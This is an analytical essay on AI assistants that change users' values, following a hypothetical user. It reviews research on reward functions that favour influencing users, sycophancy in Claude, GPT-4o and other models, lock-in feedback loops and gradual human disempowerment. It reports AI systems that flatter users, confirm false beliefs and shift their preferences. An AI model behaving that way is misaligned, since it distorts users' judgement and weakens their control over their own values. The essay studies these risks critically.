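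If Mara had known how she would change, she could have decided in advance whether she wanted to. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) argues that such knowledge is sometimes impossible. A transformative experience teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and changes what they care about most. Paul's invented example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have done it recommend it warmly, but they now judge the choice as vampires. Her real-life example is having a child.

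The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the objection that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Similarly, Mara may have learned at school what it is like to live for grades. But her values could still change in ways she didn't expect, perhaps gradually. In the encyclopedia's example of love, having coffee or dinner with someone doesn't transform a person, but a decades-long relationship does.

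Asking people afterwards isn't a reliable test either. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of governments "nudging" people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to think. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government nudging someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. The person comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it changed the values the person uses to judge it. Mara's assistant could pass in the same way. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test gives no single answer for some life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

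Mara's earlier values shouldn't automatically take priority either. If they did, no one could improve their values through experience, which is what Nguyen wants people to do.

### AI that changes the preferences it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a formula for how good each outcome is, and treat that function as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The value of a plan is then:

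value of a plan = sum over all steps of [how good that step is, according to the chosen values]

The difficulty is in choosing the values. Suppose Mara's assistant can either score her every year for three years or never score her. She starts with her old values, which stay the same if it never scores her. If it does, she has new values from the end of the first year. The two sets of values rate each year as follows:

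| | A year with the score | A year without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old values | 4 | 7 |
| New values | 9 | 3 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the values. In this invented case, they give the following results:

| Rule | Score every year | Never score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the values she starts with | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | Don't score |
| Use the values she holds at the start of each year | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 | 21 | Score |
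| Use the values she ends with | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 21 | Score |
| Use her current values and look only one year ahead | 4 | 7 | Don't score |
| Use the values she would have had without the assistant | 12 | 21 | Don't score |
| Use her values at the start of each year, but allow only plans that don't influence them | Not allowed | 21 | Don't score |
| Use whichever values somebody has decided are correct | 12 (old) or 27 (new) | 21 (old) or 9 (new) | Depends on the decision |
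| Allow only plans that both sets of values rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Not allowed, as the old values prefer 21 to 12 | Allowed | Don't score |

The second rule can favor changing Mara, even though it seems respectful because it judges each year by what she cares about at the time. Scoring lowers the first year's result by 3 points (4 instead of 7) and raises every later year's by 2 (9 instead of 7). The total is therefore lower over two years but higher over three, and the advantage keeps growing after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of simple cases: if life under the new values scores higher on average than any life without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose to change the person.

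Planning only one year ahead avoids this problem but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gains attention immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to choose it.

The result of using Mara's starting values depends on when the assistant starts counting. If it applies the rule again after three years of scoring her, it will treat her new values as the starting ones and keep scoring her. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The rule can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

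The last rule in the table protects both sets of values, but often the only plan it allows is to do nothing. It would rule out many useful tutors and therapists, whose purpose is partly to change people.

Pettigrew suggests that people who face such choices themselves could compromise by treating their past, present and future selves as a group and weighing the values of all these selves together. A simplified version for Mara favours scoring unless her old values get more than two-thirds of the weight, but the right weight can't be worked out from the numbers. Paul objects that this approach treats a person's future selves too much like other people, and doubts that the different selves' values can be compared on one scale. The same doubt applies to the two rules in the table that clearly favour scoring, because both compare points under the new values with points under the old.

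The numbers also leave out how the change came about. Suppose the same table described a heavy drinker who begins treatment, with old values that favour drinking and new ones that favour sobriety. Most people would then side with the new values. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story can make the same influence in their own examples seem desirable. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that AI systems need richer models of what people value, so that they can distinguish a change of mind that people would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure. They acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical.

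Carroll and colleagues think common training methods already resemble some of these rules. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time resembles the rule that uses a person's values at each moment. Chatbot training often uses people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to the rule that uses their values at the end. This may encourage a model to flatter those people or hide information from them. The analysis shows what the training rewards in simplified models, but not how strongly real products affect their users.

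### From metrics to conversation

Nguyen focuses on metrics because they are the starkest case, but says there are other forms of value capture. Mara's assistant is easy to classify because it gives her a number. A chatbot that only talks is harder to classify, because Nguyen's argument relies on institutional measures being rigid, and a chatbot can adapt to the details of someone's life. Such a chatbot might even help people refine their values. For example, Edelman and colleagues imagine an assistant that works out that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" more than a long life.

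A conversation can supply a simplified value even without a number. Suppose a chatbot tells someone who feels tired to "protect your energy", and they start using the phrase to decide which friends to see. If they never ask what it leaves out, this meets Nguyen's definition. An assistant could also record that a user "wants to be productive" and base years of advice on that note. The words may have been the user's own, but the assistant would have fixed their meaning. By contrast, someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails may depend on it heavily without any change in their values.

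A company can also judge its chatbot by a crude measure that its users don't care about, such as the time they spend using it. The measure may then have replaced the company's own values but not the users'.

Value capture can happen without persuasion, since nobody argued John and Shelley into skipping the opera. Persuasion can give people values they later make their own, as with Nguyen's friend and jazz. Manipulation can lead to value capture. But someone can manipulate a customer into buying a sofa without changing what the customer cares about, and a well-meant measure can capture people's values without anyone manipulating them.

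Economic value capture, where a company keeps most of the gains from a product or its users' data, is also different from a simplified measure replacing a person's own values. A free step counter that collects no data and makes no money could still lead its owner to skip the opera to get more steps.

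## Evidence from people who chose to use AI assistants

Nguyen's main examples of value capture don't involve AI assistants, and researchers have only recently started to measure how assistants affect the people who choose to use them. Most of their studies cover a single conversation or a few weeks, and they measure related things, such as dependence and poor judgment, rather than value capture itself.

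### One week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for situational disempowerment. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values.

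The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or subtly pressure them into putting economic needs first. It might also draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values.

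A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They asked whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions, which is different from showing that it did. A small AI model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The top two levels looked like this:

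| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs or fails to challenge them | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

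Of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, reality distortion was most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rated severe less often, but each in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment was higher among vulnerable users, though vulnerability is not itself disempowerment. The potential also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

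These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

The figure of 0.076% is less certain than it looks. To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good enough for sorting conversations roughly, but not for measuring something so rare. In the whole sample, 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,000 as severe, that alone would produce about 1,100. A separate check found errors in the other direction, with the small model discarding about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

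Sharma and colleagues also judged each conversation alone, so they would probably have missed a change as gradual as Mara's.

### Regret and approval

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Users said they regretted following Claude's advice, or described acting on a false belief that Claude had supported. Sharma and colleagues found such signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations (about 270) and of distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720).

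Some of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Afterwards they said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had used the assistant voluntarily, and users who relied on Claude in this way typically asked it for the exact words. By contrast, most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

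Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actual distortion of value judgments, the category closest to value capture. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because their method detects a harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. The method would miss Mara's case, because she would tell her assistant that she was satisfied.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. For example, if newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about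 them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. These users clearly didn't dislike the answers they got, but nobody knows how they would have rated more careful ones.

These ratings matter because developers often train their models with the help of a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts, chosen to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger groups of these answers. If the preference model gave higher scores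 to disempowering answers, they should have made up a growing share of the selected answers as the groups got larger. Their share hardly changed, so this preference model doesn't seem to cause disempowering answers, but it doesn't do much to prevent them either.

Two of the four authors, including Sharma, list Anthropic as their employer, and an Anthropic model did the rating. The company has an interest in low numbers, and outsiders can't read the private conversations to check them. However, the rising trend and the high approval ratings are not good publicity for Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants.

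### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI had already found that giving users' ratings too much influence on training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too much. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which the company had intended.

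The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in a trial rated the new version well, so OpenAI released it. Users' approval had also helped to create the flattery.

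OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The flattery was obvious enough that users complained within days, but a milder version might have pleased them for much longer.

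### What flattery does in one conversation

Experiments can show more than ratings can about whether flattery harms the people who enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is and found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. The forum had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

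In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 1.04 points (about 25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (about 10%). Yet they rated the AI's answers 9% better and said they were more likely to use it again.

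The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imaginary conflicts and written replies, with 1,605 participants. In one of them, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. Changing the AI's tone to be warmer or more machine-like also made no significant difference to their judgment. If this holds outside the laboratory, telling users they are talking to a machine does little to protect them from the influence of flattering replies.

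Cheng and colleagues did not compare the two AIs with a neutral one, because people often took "neutral" answers as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI making people feel guilty, rather than from the flattering one making them feel righteous. The experiments also measured people's judgments and intentions right after a single exchange, and people who did not intend to apologise then may still have done so later.

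### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with both problems. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. To make the neutral AI properly neutral, they used a second step to remove any validating language from its answers. People with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about matters such as relationships and habits. The table compares the flattering AI with the neutral one:

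| Outcome | Result with the flattering AI | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
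| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much people typically vary. A *d* of 0.20 is small. Assuming satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the flattering AI would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The groups with different AIs also didn't differ in emotional well-being.

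Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering AI made people's relationships seem worse by comparison. People felt clearly better understood by the humans in their lives than by the neutral AI, but that gap almost disappeared with the flattering AI. This change seemed to explain part of the drop in satisfaction.

The effects could be smaller in ordinary life, because the researchers chose topics in which the user was doing something questionable, such as neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do some damage. The effects could also be larger, because the researchers erased the AI's memory after every conversation, whereas many real assistants remember their users.

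In a separate study, 500 people had short conversations with all three AIs, without labels, and chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

People tried the alternatives and were free to refuse any of them, but their choice is weak evidence of consent because nobody had told them that one AI was built to agree with them, or that three weeks of using it might make their friends seem less satisfying. Their choice shows what they prefer, not what they would accept if they knew the effects. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether warnings would change people's choices. If many people still chose the flattering AI after reading the results in the table, and the effects then appeared, that would be much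 better evidence that they had consented to the harm.

### Longer studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly longer trial, in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how engaging its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

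The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't establish that heavy use harms people, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use at random. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both the loneliness and the heavier use. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because everyone in it had one.

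404 Media describes two other studies from a single lab. In one, new college students texted either a chatbot or a random stranger, and only texting the stranger had a significant effect on loneliness. The other surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and linked heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness. A year is much better than four weeks, but that link alone doesn't show which causes which.

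We can't infer much from these results about a period as long as Mara's, because three weeks is about 2% of three years and there is no simple way to extrapolate. If people's satisfaction kept falling by 0.19 points every three weeks, it would drop by almost 10 points in three years, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The effect must therefore slow down or stop at some point, but that could happen after a month or only after most of the damage is done. The effect could also reverse if people get bored with an assistant that always agrees with them.

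### Testing answers and following people

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance on AI to the baseline safety tests for its future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. According to an addendum to the safety documentation for GPT-5, another language model checks whether ChatGPT's answers break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The Decoder reported that the share of answers that followed the rules rose from 50% to 97% in the company's own tests.

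The answers improved greatly, but the test measures what ChatGPT writes, not whether people come to depend on it. People could become dependent on an assistant even if all its answers follow the rules. OpenAI is also working on recognising risks that become clear only over time, which it calls "a difficult, long-term challenge" in an undated post. The company says this work focuses on self-harm and harm to others, which leaves out ordinary emotional reliance.

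Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that no test of single answers could settle the question. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is kind and plausible and breaks no rule, so a reviewer could approve every one. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it hard to consider any others.

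The argument is mainly that a company that finds no unacceptable answers in a sample has learned something about those answers, but can't conclude that the product is safe to use every day for years. Long-term safety also depends on repetition, the order of events, what the assistant remembers and how the user changes. Simulated users can help find worrying patterns, but Li and colleagues point out that a simulated user's distress or dependence doesn't show what would happen to a person.

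The paper does not treat long use as harmful in itself. Advice is supposed to change people, and some studies have found that AI companions make people feel less lonely for a while. So anyone who claims that an assistant does harm over time has to name the bad outcome and show that the assistant contributes to it. The paper is a position piece with no new data, and its main example is hypothetical, so it gives reasons to look for slow harms but doesn't show how common they are.

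Li and colleagues argue that the evidence should match what the product is for, so a tool for one isolated task needs much less than an assistant that gives personal advice every day. This is their reply to companies that might object that long studies would delay useful products. They also don't ask for certainty before release, since researchers could keep collecting evidence while people use the product. Privacy is a harder problem, because following people over time means keeping a record of their most personal conversations. Li and colleagues want such studies to collect as little as possible, with consent.

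The provider of an assistant like Mara's could ask new users what they care about, randomly give half of them a version without the weekly score, and compare the two groups over three years. This would show whether the score changes how people live. The researchers would still have to decide at the start which changes count as harm.

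## When the people affected cannot contest the result

A three-year trial might show that a weekly score changes how people live, but it wouldn't help someone like Mara do anything about it. For that she needs contestability, the practical ability of the people affected by an arrangement to challenge, correct, reverse or leave it. In version 3 of her story she signed up freely and knew about the scoring, yet she could fail at every step of contesting the result:

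- She has to notice the effect. Mara sees her friends a little less each month, but she now judges her life by the score, and the score is rising.
- She has to understand where it comes from. If she does notice, she may blame her age or her job, because she can't see how her friendships would have gone without the assistant.
- She needs to object to someone who has to answer. The app has a feedback form, but nobody at the company has to read it.
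- Someone has to be able to correct the result. An employee might agree that a friend's birthday shouldn't lower a score, but be unable to change the formula or the three years of plans that rest on it.
- She has to be able to leave at a cost she can bear. If she leaves, she loses her records and has to rebuild her budget and routines without them.

A right to withdraw consent only helps people leave. The earlier steps of noticing and contesting a problem often matter more, and people can't contest a problem they haven't noticed. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users who read their own conversations one exchange at a time are unlikely to detect a drift over months. The developer can see the same drift in its data on many users. People who never chose a system may be even worse off. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment,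 and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that they often can't inspect it, challenge its decisions or influence its goals.

### How a false belief can become permanent

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, mistakes become permanent when many people use the same AI, even though each person has some evidence of their own.

Their model has one AI and a group of people who all want to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps taking new, imperfect measurements. The people talk to the AI but not to each other, and they repeat the following steps:

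1. Each person tells the AI their estimate and how confident they are in it.
2. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result.
3. Each person combines the announcement with their own measurements, as if it were independent evidence.
4. Each person reports their new, more confident estimate to the AI.

The mistake is in step 3. The announcement already includes what the person told the AI earlier, so the person counts their own evidence twice, and the AI then counts it again. Real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but the confidence gained from recounting it can compound. If it does, it eventually outweighs all new measurements, and the group's early errors become permanent.

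Whether this happens depends on the number of agents N (the people plus the AI), the weight λ₁ that the AI gives each person's report, and the weight λ₂ that each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means treating their estimate as a tenth as precise as they claim. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by:

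(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the probability of that is zero.

With N = 101, there are 100 people and one AI. If both weights are exactly 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If both are 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group will never reach the truth, even though everyone gives little weight to what they hear. In numerical simulations, the groups found the truth when the product was 0.9, and all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

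"False" here means only that the belief isn't exactly right. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and the average of a hundred people's first measurements may be close to the truth. It's more worrying that the group stops responding to new evidence.

The threshold for the weights falls as the group grows, so with a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues note that people also tend to give less weight to large groups, and that a poll of five million may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people's opinions also work against lock-in. Nobody knows how strong these forces are compared with the feedback loop. The model also assumes that people don't recognise their own opinions when the AI repeats them.

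The empirical tests gave mixed results. In one, the language model GPT-4.1-Nano simulated 100 people and an authority they consulted on four topics from a Reddit debate forum. The authority got its views from the group. Opinions that had been divided ended up clustered near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can occur when opinions are expressed in ordinary language, but it isn't much evidence about real users because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority.

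The other test used 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over time, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as one would expect if new versions learn from users and pass their views back. Other measures gave less consistent results. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, the effects on all six measures were negative, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer concepts because they are learning what it does well, even if their beliefs remain as varied as before.

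### The trust trap

A similar loop can form between one person and an assistant that adapts to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a person's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. The assistant keeps updating its estimate to match the person. The person learns from experience and friends, but the assistant also pulls their values towards its estimate, which is based on their past.

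Suppose conditions change at a constant speed. If we leave out friends and random changes, the person ends up a fixed number of steps behind:

person's lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the paper's default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

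| Strength of the pull (α) | Person's lag behind current conditions | Assistant's lag behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 (the default) | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

Tomašev and colleagues assume that people keep using an assistant as long as its picture of them is close to their values. In the table, the gap between the two is 10 steps no matter how far the assistant holds the person back. The trust trap is that someone held back by 100 steps has no more reason to stop using the assistant than someone who isn't held back at all. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because the gap looks smaller to the user than it is.

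The lag may be temporary, unlike the false belief in the lock-in theorem. After one sudden change in conditions, users strongly pulled by the assistant were still badly adapted when the 150-step simulation ended, but the same equations imply that they would eventually catch up if nothing else changed. The model also keeps the assistant's pull constant even when people use it less, so it probably overstates how trapped people are if they lose interest. An assistant that updates its picture quickly does much less damage.

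The proposed solution is an assistant that reduces its influence when its user is struggling to adapt. It would need a way to tell which values suit the user's circumstances, but the model takes these as given. The model also assumes that people should adapt to every change, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people from harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

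Mara's assistant changed her values through the score before it preserved them. The trust trap might help explain why they stay changed. Suppose she has a child and the old scoring no longer suits her life. After three years of learning that she likes high-scoring weeks, the assistant may keep steering her back to them.

### Many voluntary choices, less influence for everyone

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of whole societies without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people.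 Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies.

If AI does most of this work, these incentives weaken. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, highlights a similar point about culture. In the past, a way of life could survive only if it kept people economically productive, but this limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

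People can lose influence to AI without anyone intending it. Suppose a freight company lets an AI choose its suppliers because the AI decides faster than its managers. Its rivals have to follow or lose customers, and each company then needs fewer people. The companies adopt AI voluntarily, but many of the people who lose influence had no part in the decision. Individuals also find it harder to refuse AI once other people use it for most of their work and social lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

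People would find it difficult to contest the result. They might not notice they were losing influence while they were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet even their basic needs. Companies that profit could use their money to influence governments and public opinion. And because no single company caused the change, none would have to answer for it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent and even lead to human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

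Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this argument includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out people's resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

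This is a good objection to the idea that people would be passive, but it is weaker against the main argument. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

Timing therefore seems to matter most. People may be able to prevent disempowerment if they win lasting protections while they still have leverage. Lock-in could help them, because early decisions can be hard to reverse whether they are good or bad. Jedlička gives the example of the British railway gauge, which an Act of 1846 settled. Early legal protections for people's influence might also last, though repealing a law is easier than rebuilding a railway.

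### When a company keeps the gains

Economic value capture, where a company keeps most of the gains, can happen even when users can contest the result. Suppose an assistant is worth £100 a month to its user. If it costs £20, the user keeps most of the gain, and if it costs £90, the company does. As long as the user understands the price and can easily leave, the split is only a question of distribution. A user who thinks £90 is unfair can say so and cancel.

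A company has more power over users who can't easily leave. Suppose a rival sells an equally good assistant for £20 a month, but switching would cost the user £600 in lost records and time. The user's current provider can charge up to £50 a month more than the rival, and the user still wouldn't save money by switching within the first year. The provider therefore profits from making it hard to leave, and can spend some of that profit lobbying against rules that would make leaving easier.

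A provider that keeps the gains from users' data can also make it harder for them to object. LaCroix argues that an imbalance of information is a form of power. If only the provider can compare thousands of users over three years, no one else can discover that high scorers tend to lose their friends. Mara would need that comparison to show that her case was more than bad luck.

People can be unable to contest a decision even when nobody profits from it. For example, a public agency might use a free AI system to decide who gets housing support and allow no appeals. In version 4 of Mara's story, she can't challenge a score or move her records because of restrictions that also exist in version 3. The company's profit only makes the managers less likely to remove those restrictions.

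### Duties for developers

Lange proposes treating the developers of AI assistants as fiduciaries, a legal term for people such as trustees who make decisions about someone else's interests and have to act for that person's benefit. Developers take on this role when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for its users and invites them to rely on it for months. The terms of service don't settle everything the developer owes them. Lange describes four duties, which would help with different parts of contestability:

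| Duty | What it requires of the developer | How it could help Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Monitor many users for harms that build up slowly, and respond to them | Someone might notice the effect |
| Candour | Give notice of important changes, with reasons, and let users keep their history | She could understand changes and leave more easily |
| Good faith | Change the product only for reasons consistent with what users signed up for, and record those reasons | She could challenge a change |
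| Loyalty | Don't put the company's interest in engagement above users' interests | She might have less to object to |

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the client can't rely on her judgment. This view would help Mara, since harm is hard to establish in her case. In version 4, the managers have a conflict of interest whether or not the score is bad for her. By Lange's rule, they should remove the conflict, keep it from influencing decisions about the product, or stop the activity.

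But the duties can conflict. Suppose the company discovers that its score weakens users' friendships and decides to remove it. The duty of care seems to support this. However, Lange also considers a developer who makes an assistant push back more often for users' own good, announces the change in advance, and expects to lose business. Lange thinks this still breaches good faith, because users didn't sign up for the developer's view of how they should live. Users who are satisfied with the score could object to its removal for the same reason. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could help decide whether users have missed a harm or simply want something the developer dislikes. Such reviewers would be better placed than the company to judge Mara's case, but they too would have to decide which values to judge it by.

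The legal scholars Khan and Pozen have criticised a broader proposal to make digital platforms fiduciaries. According to Lange, they object that platforms have built-in conflicts of interest, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the label could displace stronger regulation. In response, Lange limits the proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and offers it as an addition to regulation. The conflict of interest remains, and Lange admits that it is hard to separate engagement from what developers train their assistants to do with current methods. The proposal covers only voluntary use of systems that a developer hosts, and it doesn't give users a legal remedy, so Mara couldn't sue under it. Her neglected friend has no standing either, because the duties are owed to users.

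### Complaints and portable records

Her friend would have standing under the proposal in *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025), which would require operators to get explicit approval from everyone their AI systems affect, including people who don't use them. Operators would explain a system's purpose and risks before asking for approval, which would expire after a set time. People could complain if they had never approved a system that affected them, or if its effects differed from what they had approved. Penalties could include fines, changes to the system or a halt to its use.

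For example, a teacher who wants to use a language model to grade essays would ask parents and school administrators to approve it for one school year. If the teacher had misinformed them about the model's environmental impact, the teacher would stop using it. If the false information came from the model's provider, the teacher could complain to the provider. People then have someone to object to at each stage, even when several organisations share responsibility.

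Mara would have trouble complaining on either ground. She approved the scoring, and the assistant scores her as promised, although she could argue that nobody had described its effect on her values. An expiry date would help more, because the company would have to ask her again. But after three years of living by the score, she might well renew. Her friend could complain that he never approved anything, but letting everyone Mara knows veto how she plans her week would be strange. Hodel and Kotut call their ideal "practically infeasible" and offer it as a way to rethink regulation.

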